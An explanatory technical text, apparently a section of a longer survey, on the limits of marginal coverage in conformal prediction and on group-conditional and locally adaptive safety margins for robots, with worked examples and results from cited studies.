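A marginal guarantee limits how many situations can have low coverage, but it doesn't identify them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any δ, coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\delta$ in a share of at least $1-\delta$ of situations. A 90% guarantee therefore ensures at least 80% coverage in half of all situations and at least 50% coverage in four fifths of them, but the bound falls to zero when the share reaches 90%.

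With a 99.5% margin and δ = 0.05, the same formula gives at least 90% coverage in 95% of situations, but the engineers still wouldn't know whether the robot is in one of the remaining 5% of situations.

Colombo also derives a bound that can be tighter when coverage varies little from one situation to another. Using it requires an estimate of the variance in coverage, which Colombo obtains by counting hits and misses among the nearest neighbours of each test point. The experiments use about $\log n$ neighbours, or roughly five for the dataset about crime in US communities. Even if true coverage were 95% everywhere, coverage estimates based on five neighbours would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5 = 0.0095 by chance. The variance estimates for the four methods on this dataset were between 0.007 and 0.010, so they don't show whether true coverage varied.

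### What counts as the same situation

Conditional coverage is how often the predicted range would contain the actual outcome if the same situation were repeated many times, but each exact situation happens only once. To measure it, engineers have to group the robot's stop with other stops they consider similar, and the result depends on which stops they include.

Suppose the robot brakes on a wet floor, at low speed and with a full load. The engineers look up how often the 12 cm margin was sufficient in 1,000 earlier stops:

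| Stops used for comparison | Number | Within the margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Wet floor | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| Wet floor, low speed | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Wet floor, low speed, full load | 5 | 1 | 20% |

All four percentages describe groups that include this stop. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference-class problem. The last group is most similar to the current stop, but one success in five is compatible with a true coverage between 0.5% and 72% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval). A larger group gives a more precise estimate, but its stops are less similar to this one.

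Whether the theorem applies also depends on what the robot records. If it records only whether the floor is wet, there are just two situations, and both recur. Vovk notes that a method can then use only the calibration data from the same situation and reach exact conditional coverage with a narrow region. If the robot also records a continuous clock reading, every situation is unique and the impossibility result applies again, even if the time has no effect on braking.

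Rounding the measurements helps only if few distinct situations remain. If 10,000 equally likely situations remain and the data contain 1,000 stops, any particular situation has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in the data. The region must then still contain at least 80% of the possible braking distances on average, by the same argument as with the two hospitals.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies a related problem, confidence intervals for the average outcome in each situation. When the number of possible situations is far above $n^2$, where $n$ is the sample size, a sample almost never contains the same situation twice, so the situations behave like a continuum. For 1,000 stops, $n^2$ is a million, and four features recorded in 100 steps each already give 100 million situations. With fewer situations, these intervals can become arbitrarily short as data accumulate,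 even if most situations never appear in the sample. The average braking distance is therefore an easier target than the distance at the next stop.

Describing the situation in more detail eventually changes what 90% coverage means. If the robot knew the exact state of its tyres and of every puddle, the braking distance might have only one possible value. The margin would then be either sufficient or too small, so conditional coverage would be either 100% or zero.

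### Regions that only look personalised

Many methods produce regions whose size changes with the situation, so they look tailored to each case, but they may still have only a marginal guarantee. Lei and Wasserman give an example in which the situation $x$ and the outcome $y$ are independent standard normal variables. Since $x$ carries no information about $y$, the sensible 90% region is the interval from −1.64 to 1.64 at every $x$. But the smallest area in the plane that contains 90% of the points is a disc of radius 2.15. Intervals read off this disc differ at almost every $x$ and have exactly 90% coverage overall, but coverage is 97% at $x = 0$ and 56% at $x = 2$. Beyond the edge of the disc, where 3% of the situations lie, the region is empty.

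Varying the width of the regions usually improves them. On one dataset in Candès's slides, fixed-width regions had an average coverage of 91.4% and a length of 2.91. An adaptive method had almost the same coverage, 91.0%, with regions a quarter shorter on average, but its guarantee was still marginal, meaning it held only on average over all cases.

Medical writers sometimes overlook this limit. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman (2024) lists individualised uncertainty as the first of several misconceptions. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that argues that each patient is unique and that doctors need reliable advice for every one of them, then recommends conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman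 agrees with the goal but objects that conformal prediction can offer only relaxed versions of conditional coverage. In a reply to a reader, she explains that people see that the method uses information about the individual case and conclude that its coverage holds for that case.

She also criticises the opposite mistake of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one has only marginal coverage. Other versions guarantee coverage within groups or classes. One commenter, who works with health insurance claims, reported good coverage over long periods, even through the Covid pandemic. The commenter makes predictions in batches, where an average error rate is useful, but doubted that such a rate would help an individual patient decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile. A robot's planner is more like the patient, because it has to decide about one stop.

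### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies only when the distribution can be arbitrary and the guarantee must hold for the next case in every exact situation. So engineers can avoid its conclusion by accepting a weaker guarantee or making assumptions about the distribution. They can guarantee coverage only within groups of situations that recur often enough to measure, such as wet floors ("Separate safety margins for separate groups of situations"). Or they can assume that errors change smoothly from one situation to the next, which excludes the second hospital, and adjust the margin gradually to match ("Safety margins that vary continuously with the situation").

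Stronger assumptions can restore a guarantee at every point. Vovk mentions that useful prediction regions with exact conditional coverage exist if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise. For robots, the corresponding assumptions are about how the robot moves (see "Error bounds that hold at every state, given assumptions about the dynamics"). Finally, engineers can give up the guarantee for the next stop and instead control the share of misses over a long period (see "Adjusting to recent errors, and the argument that averages are enough").

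## Separate safety margins for separate groups of situations

The hospital's engineers can get 90% coverage on wet floors and on dry floors separately, although no method can guarantee it in every exact situation from data alone. They sort the calibration stops by whether the floor was wet or dry and compute a margin from each set. The robot then uses perhaps 30 cm on wet floors and 9 cm on dry ones, instead of 12 cm everywhere. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles. Vladimir Vovk and co-authors introduced it in 2003.

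In general, a function $g$ assigns each stop to one of several groups. If group $j$ has $n_j$ calibration errors, its margin $q_j$ is the error at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n_j+1) \rceil$ among them. The method guarantees group-conditional coverage:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid \text{the new stop is in group } j\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } j .$$

The proof is the same ranking argument as before, applied to one group at a time. If all stops are exchangeable, the wet stops are exchangeable among themselves, so the error of a new wet stop is equally likely to take any rank among the wet errors. The engineers have to define the groups without looking at these errors. Otherwise they could put the worst slides in their own group, which would make the other margins too small.

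Separate margins also keep their coverage when the mix of situations changes. With a 90% margin for each type of floor, overall coverage stays at 90% even in a week when cleaning leaves more floors wet, as long as wet floors don't get more slippery.

The robot must also detect which group its situation belongs to. If its camera labels some wet floors as dry, the robot uses the 9 cm dry-floor margin there. The engineers can sort the calibration stops by the camera's label, and the guarantee then holds on average across all floors labeled dry. On the wet floors among them, the margin may still be sufficient less often than the guarantee promises.

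### How much data each group needs

Each group needs at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ errors of its own for its margin to be finite, the same minimum as for a single margin.

| Coverage target in the group | Fewest calibration points in the group | Stops to record, on average, if the group makes up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9,990 |

If a group has exactly this minimum number of calibration examples, its margin equals its largest error, and the resulting coverage is very uncertain. By the binomial formula, each row has about a 13% chance of getting a calibration set whose true miss rate is more than twice the accepted one. For nine wet stops, a miss rate that high means coverage below 80%.

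The number of stops required grows quickly when engineers group situations by several features at once. The hospital robot's 60 combinations of floor, speed and load need at least 540 stops for 90% margins and 5,940 for 99% margins, even if every combination is equally common. Engineers can merge rare combinations to reduce the data needed, but the guarantee then holds only on average over the merged group.

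### Stricter margins near the edge of the camera's view

The groups don't all need the same target. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) studied a robot that uses a camera to follow another robot. The follower has to stay between 0.3 and 3 m behind the leader and keep it within about 44° of the camera's axis. The follower's estimate of the leader's position gets worse towards the edge of the image, where an error is also most likely to make it lose the leader.

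They define three groups by how close the estimated position is to the nearest limit, in metres for distance and radians for angle. In the riskiest group, where less than 0.1 remains, they accept a miss rate of 1%. They accept 10% in the middle group and 45% in the safest, where more than 0.45 remains and an error does little harm. For each of 450 calibration runs, they record the largest error while the robot was in each group. If all 450 runs entered the riskiest group, its margin is the fourth-largest error recorded for that group.

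A safety filter then changes the follower's command as little as possible while keeping the leader in view, even if the estimate is wrong by the full margin. To stop the margin from jumping at the border between two groups, the filter reduces it gradually on the safer side, so the margin used is never smaller than the current group's own.

With a separate margin for each group, the follower succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated trials on an oval track. It succeeded in 4 with no margin for perception errors, 23 with a single margin from the safest group, and 73 with a single margin from the riskiest group. The riskiest group's margin often failed because it was so large that no command could satisfy it. Suganda and Hu did not test an ordinary margin computed from all the errors together, so the trials do not show how much separate margins improve on the usual method.

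Their theorem guarantees a success rate of only $1 - (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44\%$, well below 95%, because it adds up the three accepted miss rates. Most of the loss comes from the safest group, where a miss rarely matters but still counts in full. The calibration doesn't support the theorem's separate bound for runs that pass through a particular combination of groups, because it pools all runs that enter a group, whatever other groups they pass through. The 44% for all runs together doesn't depend on that bound, but it assumes that the calibration runs used the same controller as the runs it covers, and the engineers can compute that controller's margins only after the calibration runs.

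### Groups that depend on where the robot ends up

A situation's group can also depend on the outcome. When a robot arm pushes a peg towards a hole, the peg may move freely, touch a surface with a corner or slide along it. Contact changes the uncertainty, because a peg pressed against a surface cannot be beyond it. The robot also has to predict which kind of contact comes next.

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) handles this with a method called CaPTURe. Its motion model returns a cloud of possible next positions, and the score is the distance from the true position to one of the nearest points in the cloud. Engineers define the contact modes in advance, and a decision tree then forms groups from the robot's state, its command and the next contact mode. Since the robot doesn't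 know the next mode when it plans, the software builds a region for each possible mode using that mode's margin, then joins the regions. The method also excludes physically impossible positions inside a wall.

They first tested it on a simulated marble labyrinth, a tilting board with walls and pits. The table gives coverage over 427,680 test cases; the target coverage is 90%. The first method uses the same kind of point cloud with a slightly different score.

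| How the method groups its margins | All cases | Next position in free space | Against a wall | In a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for all | 90.0% | 76.4% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| By state and command | 90.1% | 83.7% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| By state, command and next contact mode | 90.2% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |

The second row shows that grouping by one feature doesn't ensure coverage in groups defined by another. Its margins vary with the marble's state and the command, but coverage in free space is still only 84%. The last method's regions are about 40% larger on average than those with one margin, partly because the single margin is too small in free space. The last method's guarantee applies to the groups that the tree forms, which may mix several contact modes, so it doesn't guarantee the even coverage across modes seen in the experiment.

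The marble reached its goal in 91% of 180 runs with CaPTURe, 71% with one margin and 73% without calibration. In a second simulation, a robot arm had five seconds to push an 8 mm peg into a 9 mm hole from 50 starting positions. It succeeded in 78% of attempts with CaPTURe, 48% with one margin and 14% without calibration.

Marques and colleagues also tried a version that measures the distance to the nearest point in the cloud. It had about the same coverage in every contact mode, but its irregular regions were hard to plan with. In the middle section of the labyrinth, success fell from 90% to 7%, and almost all the failures happened because the marble ran out of time. For the peg, success fell from 78% to 20%. A region can therefore reach the target coverage in each group and still not be useful for planning.

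### Warnings that fire when the danger is real

For a warning system, the important group is the runs that go wrong. Suppose the hospital robot gets into danger in 1% of deliveries. A system that never warns is right 99% of the time, so a marginal guarantee of 99% is worthless here. The engineers need a guarantee conditional on danger, such as a warning in at least 90% of dangerous deliveries.

Luo and co-authors built an alert system of this kind in *Sample-efficient safety assurances using conformal prediction* (2024). They calibrated it only on unsafe examples, using a safety score that the engineers had to supply. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces that score with human feedback.

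A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it first looks unsafe. The software keeps the state at which the person stopped it, so each unsafe run contributes one data point. During later runs, the robot gives a warning whenever its state is within a distance $r$ of one of these recorded states. The group chooses $r$ by conformal prediction so that

$$P\big(\text{warning} \mid \text{the run becomes unsafe}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon ,$$

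where ε is the accepted rate of missed dangers. They use full conformal prediction, which calibrates on the same examples that define the warning region instead of setting some aside. This matters because unsafe runs are rare, and they aim to work with about 25 examples instead of hundreds. By the usual count, a 90% guarantee still needs at least nine. With fewer, the only region that meets it contains every state.

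A warning at the moment of danger may come too late for the robot to react. The person can therefore stop the runs early, or the engineers can mark a state several time steps before each failure as the unsafe one.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 deliveries are dangerous, and the system detects 90% of those but also gives a warning in 20% of the safe ones. It then gives 9 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of its warnings are real. Nurses would soon learn to ignore them. The number of false alarms depends on how well the chosen distance separates safe from unsafe states.

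Feldman and colleagues used the method to predict when a drone steering by camera would miss a gate. They also made another drone controller switch to a backup when its planned states entered the warning region, and they report that this improved safety in tests that included 30 real flights. However, the guarantee was calibrated on the original controller's failures, and a controller that avoids the known dangers may fail in different ways.

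### Letting the data choose the groups

Engineers often don't know which groups to form. The robot may slip only above a certain speed, or only when it turns on one kind of floor. Marques and Berenson addressed this in 2024 with LUCCa (Local Uncertainty Conformal Calibration), which finds the groups in part of the calibration data. It works as follows:

1. **Predict a distribution.** The robot's motion model returns a normal distribution for the next state, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The state consists of position and velocity in two directions, so it has four components.
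2. **Score each transition.** The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the predicted distribution and the true next state $y$,
$$d_M = \sqrt{(y-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (y-\hat\mu)} ,$$
which measures the error relative to the predicted spread. An error of 2 cm gives a higher score if the model was confident to within 1 cm than if it allowed for 5 cm.
3. **Split the calibration data.** One part serves to find the groups and the other to compute the margins.
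4. **Build a decision tree.** Using the first part, the program repeatedly divides the situations in two, for example at a speed of 0.9 m/s. It picks the division that leaves the least variation in the scores on each side. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
5. **Compute a quantile for each leaf.** The second part of the data gives each leaf $k$ its own margin $\hat q_k$.
6. **Scale the covariance.** In leaf $k$, the planner multiplies $\hat\Sigma$ by
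$$\xi_k = \frac{\hat q_k^{\,2}}{\chi^2_{d,\alpha}} ,$$
where $\chi^2_{d,\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and $d$ is the number of components in the state.

If the model were exactly right, $d_M^2$ would follow this chi-squared distribution. For four components and a 90% target, the quantile is 7.78. Suppose the errors in one leaf give $\hat q_k = 5.58$. Then $\xi_k = 5.58^2/7.78 \approx 4$, so the planner multiplies the covariance by four and the prediction region becomes twice as wide in every direction. The 90% region of the scaled distribution is the set of states with $d_M^2 \le \xi_k \chi^2_{d,\alpha} = \hat q_k^{\,2}$, which is exactly the conformal region for that leaf.

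Splitting the data in step 3 keeps the guarantee valid. The tree is built to separate large scores from small ones, and some of the differences between its groups are due to chance. If the margins were computed from the same data as the tree, groups whose scores were small by chance would get margins that are too small.

The planner uses a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. It draws thousands of random command sequences, predicts where each would take the robot, and multiplies the uncertainty at each step by the factor for the current leaf. Each sequence gets a penalty that grows with the distance to the goal and the size of the uncertainty, and a large extra penalty if a prediction region touches an obstacle. The planner then combines the sequences into one, giving more weight to those with lower penalties.

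Marques and Berenson tested this on a simulated robot in four maps where the motion model was wrong in some areas. With LUCCa, the robot collided once in 120 runs. When it used the model's own uncertainty without calibration, it collided in at least 30% of the runs on every map and in 83% on the worst. Fitting the tree took 0.17 seconds, and using it added 0.3 milliseconds to each planning step. The 2024 test didn't compare LUCCa with one conformal margin for all situations, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the groups.

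### Recognising a slippery floor by its appearance

LUCCa's tree uses the robot's position on the map as one of its inputs. It can therefore learn that a particular corridor is slippery, but this doesn't help in another building. Marques and Berenson's 2026 method, OCULAR, replaces the position with what the robot sees, so engineers can calibrate in some buildings and use the result in others.

The robot's sensors measure distances and identify what each part of the image shows, such as ice or an obstacle. The software turns this into a small floor plan of the area ahead, and a neural network compresses the plan to six numbers. The tree then forms its groups from the robot's velocity, its command and these six numbers. The remaining steps are the same as in LUCCa. (The 2026 paper gives the scaling factor without the square on $\hat q_k$, which is correct only if the scores are squared distances.)

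The new building doesn't need its own calibration data, but its floors have to behave like the ones in the data. The method assumes, for example, that ice is equally slippery everywhere. Soapy water that looks like clean water would get the same margin even if the robot slides much further on it.

### The slippery-corridor test

The simulated robot in this test is a point that accelerates in two directions (a double integrator). Its motion model is correct on normal floor. On slippery floor, the robot moves 30% further per time step than the model predicts, and each command changes its velocity by 30% more. At 1.8 m/s in one direction, the robot moves 2.7 cm further than predicted in a 0.05-second time step, while random disturbances move it by only about a millimetre. The model's error is much smaller at low speed, so the robot can reduce its uncertainty by slowing down.

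Marques and Berenson used four maps, named S, L, H and U, and a 90% target. OCULAR never received data from the map on which they tested it, only from the other three. LUCCa and the single conformal margin used data from the tested map itself. For each of 2,816 to 6,656 test transitions per map, they simulated 10,000 possible next states and counted how many fell inside the prediction region. Each cell gives the coverage on normal floor, then on slippery floor:

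| Map | No calibration | One margin for all | LUCCa | OCULAR | OCULAR without the view ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 89.9% / 6.4% | 100.0% / 69.7% | 91.4% / 93.4% | 90.6% / 93.4% | 100.0% / 89.3% |
| L | 90.0% / 6.4% | 100.0% / 69.1% | 91.1% / 93.8% | 90.8% / 93.7% | 100.0% / 90.0% |
| H | 90.0% / 6.4% | 100.0% / 61.8% | 91.0% / 93.9% | 91.2% / 91.0% | 100.0% / 90.7% |
| U | 89.9% / 6.4% | 100.0% / 71.6% | 90.6% / 93.8% | 90.5% / 93.8% | 100.0% / 88.9% |

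The single margin is too large on normal floor and too small on slippery floor. It covers every outcome on normal floor, where the model was already right, but only 62% to 72% on slippery floor. Marques and Berenson also scaled the model's covariance to find the smallest regions that would cover 90% of outcomes. On normal floor, the single margin's regions had 40 to 53 times the volume of these smallest regions, which makes them about 2.6 times as wide in each of the four dimensions. OCULAR's regions were at most 5% larger than the smallest ones on normal floor and 11% to 15% larger on slippery floor.

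The robot then drove through each map 30 times. With either LUCCa or OCULAR, it reached all its goals without a collision in every run. Without calibration, it succeeded in 33% of runs on map S, 7% on map H and none on the other two.

With the single margin, the robot never succeeded. The margin's regions were far too large on most of the floor, so every command sequence touched an obstacle and received the collision penalty. The penalty therefore no longer distinguished between the sequences, and the planner steered the robot toward the goal and into the walls.

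The version without the view ahead also succeeded in every run, though it took 2% to 7% more steps than the full method. It cannot tell the floors apart, but its margins shrink at low speed, so the robot drives slowly everywhere. On these maps, speed-dependent margins were therefore enough to prevent collisions, and seeing the floor mainly saved time.

A second test, in a more realistic simulator with three snow-covered roads and simulated camera images, gives better evidence that the view ahead helps. OCULAR covered 90% to 92% of transitions on both kinds of surface, again without data from the tested road. Without the view ahead, coverage on ice was 76% to 82%. On one road, the robot collided in all 30 runs without the view ahead and completed all 30 with OCULAR. On the other two roads, both versions succeeded every time.

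### Averages within a group, one step at a time

The 90% is still an average within each group. The α/p bound applies there too, so if a tenth of the wet stops are on soapy floor, the region could miss every one of them.

OCULAR's coverage of 91% to 94% on slippery floor is also an average over all speeds and commands, and Marques and Berenson don't report coverage for each leaf. On map H, each leaf had to contain at least 300 transitions from the 70% of the data used to build the tree. The smallest leaves therefore get about 129 calibration errors each from the other 30%. With that many errors, coverage has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across calibration sets, so a tree with hundreds of leaves will have some with coverage well below 90%. Marques and Berenson also report that OCULAR can miss its target if the tree or the neural network has unsuitable settings.

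The guarantee covers only the next time step, which lasts 0.05 seconds in the corridor test. A run on map S took about 178 steps, so a 10% miss rate per step would allow about 18 misses. The planner plans nine steps ahead, but after the first step it uses its own predictions as inputs, and these differ from the calibration data. The 2024 paper proves coverage over several steps for robots that can correct their whole error at every step. This requires at least as many independent commands as state components, but the simulated robot has two commands and four state components. In that paper's simulations, coverage still exceeded 90% at every step, but these tests started from only two states.

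Real robots may behave quite differently from this simulated one. On the simulated slippery floor, commands also change the velocity more than usual, and the stronger braking nearly cancels the effect of the slipperiness. From 1 m/s at full braking, the robot stops in about 0.56 m on both the slippery floor and the normal one. On real ice it would slide further. The software also received the robot's exact position and perfect labels for everything in view.

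The calibration data came from a regular grid of positions, velocities and commands, and the coverage tests used a coarser grid over the same ranges. A planner doesn't choose evenly across these ranges, and it may choose more often from the part of a leaf where the margin is too small (see "How a planner's own choices weaken the guarantee"). The collision-free runs suggest that this did little harm here, but nobody measured coverage at the states the planner chose.

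The margin also changes abruptly between groups. If the tree divides the hospital robot's stops at 0.9 m/s, the margin at 0.91 m/s may be twice the margin at 0.89 m/s, although the braking distance hardly differs. More leaves would make these jumps smaller, but each leaf would then have fewer errors for computing its margin.

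## Safety margins that vary continuously with the situation

A margin that changes smoothly with speed, load and floor avoids jumps between groups and is computed from all the recorded stops. Most methods for computing such a margin still guarantee only marginal coverage, which is an average over all situations. How close coverage gets to 90% in each situation depends on how well a learned model describes the errors.

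### Dividing each error by its predicted size

The simplest method adds a second model, $u(x)$, which predicts how large the error will be in situation $x$. The engineers fit it to the training data and then divide each calibration error by it:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{u(x_i)} .$$

A normalised score of 2 means the error was twice the predicted size. The engineers take the usual quantile $q$ of these scores, and the robot's margin in situation $x$ is $q\,u(x)$.

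Since the engineers fix $u$ before calibration, the ranking argument applies to these scores too, and marginal coverage holds even if $u$ is badly wrong. Coverage would also be right in each situation if the errors divided by $u(x)$ had the same distribution everywhere, but the method does not ensure this.

Common choices for $u$ in Sun's survey include the average distance to the nearest training examples and the output of a model trained to predict errors. Sun warns that these estimates can be unstable and are not directly related to the quantile that the margin should match. Suppose $u$ gives the correct mean error on every floor, but the errors are normally distributed on dry floors and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a longer tail, on wet ones. If nearly all calibration stops are dry, a 99% target gives $q \approx 3.23$. Coverage on wet floors is then only 96%, so errors there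 exceed the margin four times as often as the target allows.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes another weakness. The size model learns from errors on the training data, which the predictor has already fitted, so these errors tend to be too small. A large neural network may have almost no training error, which leaves $u$ little to learn from. Calibration compensates with a larger $q$, but the margins no longer follow the differences in error between situations. If the errors are equally large everywhere, estimating their size only adds noise and makes the regions wider.

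### A wrong size estimate on wet floors

Suppose the predicted error size is 3 cm on dry floors and 10 cm on wet ones, and both are correct. Calibration gives $q = 3$, so the margins are 9 cm and 30 cm, which is what each floor needs. The table shows what happens if the size model is wrong about wet floors, assuming that 10% of stops are on wet floors, as before, and that 95% of dry-floor errors are below 10.8 cm and 45% of wet-floor errors are below 18 cm.

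| Predicted size on wet floors | Constant $q$ | Margin, dry / wet | Coverage, dry / wet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm (correct) | 3.0 | 9 / 30 cm | 90% / 90% | 90% |
| 5 cm | 3.6 | 10.8 / 18 cm | 95% / 45% | 90% |
| 3 cm (same as dry) | 4.0 | 12 / 12 cm | 97% / 27% | 90% |
| 20 cm | 2.9 | 8.7 / 58 cm | 89% / 100% | 90% |

If the model predicts half the true size of the error on wet floors, calibration raises the constant for every floor until the overall coverage rate is right. Most of the extra coverage goes to dry floors, where it isn't needed. If the model's predictions are the same for wet and dry floors, the method gives the same 12 cm as a single shared margin. Overestimating the error on wet floors is less dangerous, because the robot keeps far too much distance there and coverage on dry floors drops by only about one percentage point.

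Overall coverage is 90% in every row, so the engineers would have to check wet stops separately to find the mistake. If they have enough wet stops for that, they can also compute a separate constant for each floor. With a predicted size of 5 cm, the constant for wet floors would be 6, which gives the correct margin of 30 cm.

### Learning the quantile directly

Romano and co-authors avoid the size estimate by training a model to predict the quantiles directly. Quantile regression fits a curve $\hat t_\tau(x)$ that the outcome should stay below with probability $\tau$. It minimises the pinball loss, which penalises predictions that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 95% quantile, the loss for predicting a braking distance 1 cm too low is 19 times the loss for predicting it 1 cm too high, so the average loss is smallest when about 5% of the outcomes lie above the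 curve.

For a 90% target, the engineers fit a curve for the 5% quantile and one for the 95% quantile. The interval between them has no guarantee, so they calibrate it with the score

$$s_i = \max\{\hat t_{0.05}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat t_{0.95}(x_i)\} .$$

If the curves give 50 and 68 cm and the robot needs 71 cm, the score is 3. If it needs 60 cm, which is inside the interval, the score is −8. The final interval runs from $\hat t_{0.05}(x) - q$ to $\hat t_{0.95}(x) + q$, where $q$ is the usual quantile of the scores. A negative $q$ makes the interval shorter, which corrects models that are too cautious.

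The method, called conformalised quantile regression, guarantees marginal coverage for any quantile model. Romano and colleagues compared it with other methods on 11 datasets, using 20 random splits of each. With neural networks, the average interval length was 2.16 for a fixed width, 1.81 for normalised scores and 1.40 for the new method, all with coverage close to 90%. A quantile network without calibration covered 88.5%. They also cite an earlier study in which such networks sometimes covered well below 50% against a target of 95%. Shorter intervals at the same overall coverage suggest a better fit to each situation, but the comparison doesn't show this directly because it measured only average coverage.

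Sesia and Candès (2019) prove in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that, under additional assumptions, these intervals are asymptotically efficient, which means roughly that they approach the best possible intervals as the data grow. A robot with a few hundred recorded stops can't rely on that. The correction $q$ is also the same number of centimetres in every situation. With the error figures from the table, suppose the quantile model gives the correct 9 cm margin on dry floors but only 15 cm on wet ones. Calibration then adds about 2 cm to both, leaving the wet-floor margin 13 cm too small.

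For braking, only the upper end of the interval matters for safety, so the engineers can fit a single 90% curve and calibrate it alone. If both ends matter, Romano's group also offers a version that guarantees a separate limit on the misses at each end. With neural networks, this version increased the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58.

### Giving similar stops more weight

Localised conformal prediction, which Guan introduced in *Localized Conformal Prediction* (2021), leaves the scores alone and changes how much each one counts. A function $H(x, x')$ measures how similar two situations are and equals 1 when they are identical. Each calibration error gets the weight

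$$p_i = \frac{H(x_{n+1}, x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} H(x_{n+1}, x_j)},$$

and the margin is the weighted 90% quantile. As in reweighting by likelihood ratios, the new stop also gets a weight, with an infinite error.

One of Guan's example similarity functions is $H = \exp(-5|x-x'|)$. If $x$ is speed in metres per second, a recorded stop whose speed differs from the new stop's by 0.1 m/s has a similarity of 0.61, and one that differs by 0.5 m/s has 0.08. For a finite margin at a 90% target, the similarities of the recorded stops must add up to at least 9, because otherwise the new stop has more than 10% of the total weight. That takes nine stops at exactly the same speed, 15 that differ by 0.1 m/s, or 110 that differ by 0.5 m/s. A function that falls faster makes the margin depend more on stops at similar speeds, but it also requires more of those stops.

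When each stop is described by many features, few stops are similar in all of them. *DANCE* (2026) describes a version by Ghosh and co-authors that measures similarity between learned features instead of raw measurements. This helps only if the learned features include what affects braking.

*Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) points out that the basic method doesn't even guarantee marginal coverage. The ranking argument requires all $n+1$ errors to be treated the same way, but here the weights are centred on the new stop. Guan restores marginal coverage by adjusting the level of the quantile, though this doesn't guarantee 90% coverage locally. The software treats each stop in turn as the centre, computes its local margin, and finds the level at which these margins cover 90% of the stops.

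*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to guarantee 90% coverage on average around a chosen situation, such as a speed of 1 m/s, with closer situations counting more. In a small enough neighbourhood, this should be close to conditional coverage. But engineers have to recompute the regions for every new situation they choose, and coverage at the chosen situation itself could still be low.

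### Coverage weighted by a chosen set of functions

None of these methods lets the engineers say in advance where coverage must hold. In the paper behind Candès's slides, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès start by rewriting conditional coverage. A region has exactly $1-\alpha$ coverage in almost every situation if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0$$

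for every function $f$. The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the region contains the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $f$ decides how much each situation counts. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the equation describes marginal coverage. If it is 1 on wet floors and 0 elsewhere, it describes coverage on wet floors. No useful method can satisfy it for all functions, so the engineers choose a set of functions for which it has to hold.

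A non-negative $f$ can also reweight situations to represent a change in the robot's work, such as a week with more wet floors. If the set contains this $f$, coverage stays at 90% that week, even if the engineers don't know beforehand how much wetter the floors will be. This doesn't hold for a planner whose choices depend on the calibration data, because the weights must not depend on that data.

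The engineers pick functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_d$ and give the margin the same form:

$$g(x) = \beta_1\varphi_1(x) + \dots + \beta_d\varphi_d(x) .$$

The software then works as follows:

1. **Add the new stop.** Its error is unknown, so the software tries a value $S$.
2. **Fit the margin.** It chooses the coefficients that minimise the pinball loss over all $n+1$ errors.
3. **Check the trial value.** If $S$ is at most the fitted margin at the new stop, outcomes with that error belong to the region.

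In principle, this requires a new fit for every possible $S$, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm.

The proof relies on the loss having zero slope at its minimum. If the margin increases slightly in proportion to $f$, each covered stop adds $\alpha f(x_i)$ to the loss and each miss subtracts $(1-\alpha)f(x_i)$. These changes cancel at the minimum, so coverage weighted by $f$ is exactly $1-\alpha$ over the $n+1$ stops. The new stop is exchangeable with the others, so its expected coverage follows the same equation. Stops whose error lies exactly on the fitted margin need separate treatment, because they can push coverage above the target unless the software randomises the region.

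### Overlapping groups, and the cost of more functions

Groups are the special case in which each function is 1 inside a group and 0 outside. Unlike in Mondrian conformal prediction, the groups may overlap. The engineers could use three groups, namely all stops, wet floors and heavy loads, with the margin

$$g(x) = \beta_1 + \beta_2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{wet}\} + \beta_3\,\mathbf 1\{\text{heavy}\} .$$

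Gibbs and co-authors prove that coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$. If the errors have a continuous distribution, it is at most

$$1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(X_{n+1} \in G)} .$$

For 1,000 calibration stops and wet floors at 10%, coverage on wet floors is therefore between 90% and 93%.

The guarantee does not cover stops that are both wet and heavy. Suppose a quarter of wet stops have a heavy load. Coverage could be 75% for those and 95% for the other wet stops, which still averages 90%. To rule this out, the engineers have to add the combination as a fourth group.

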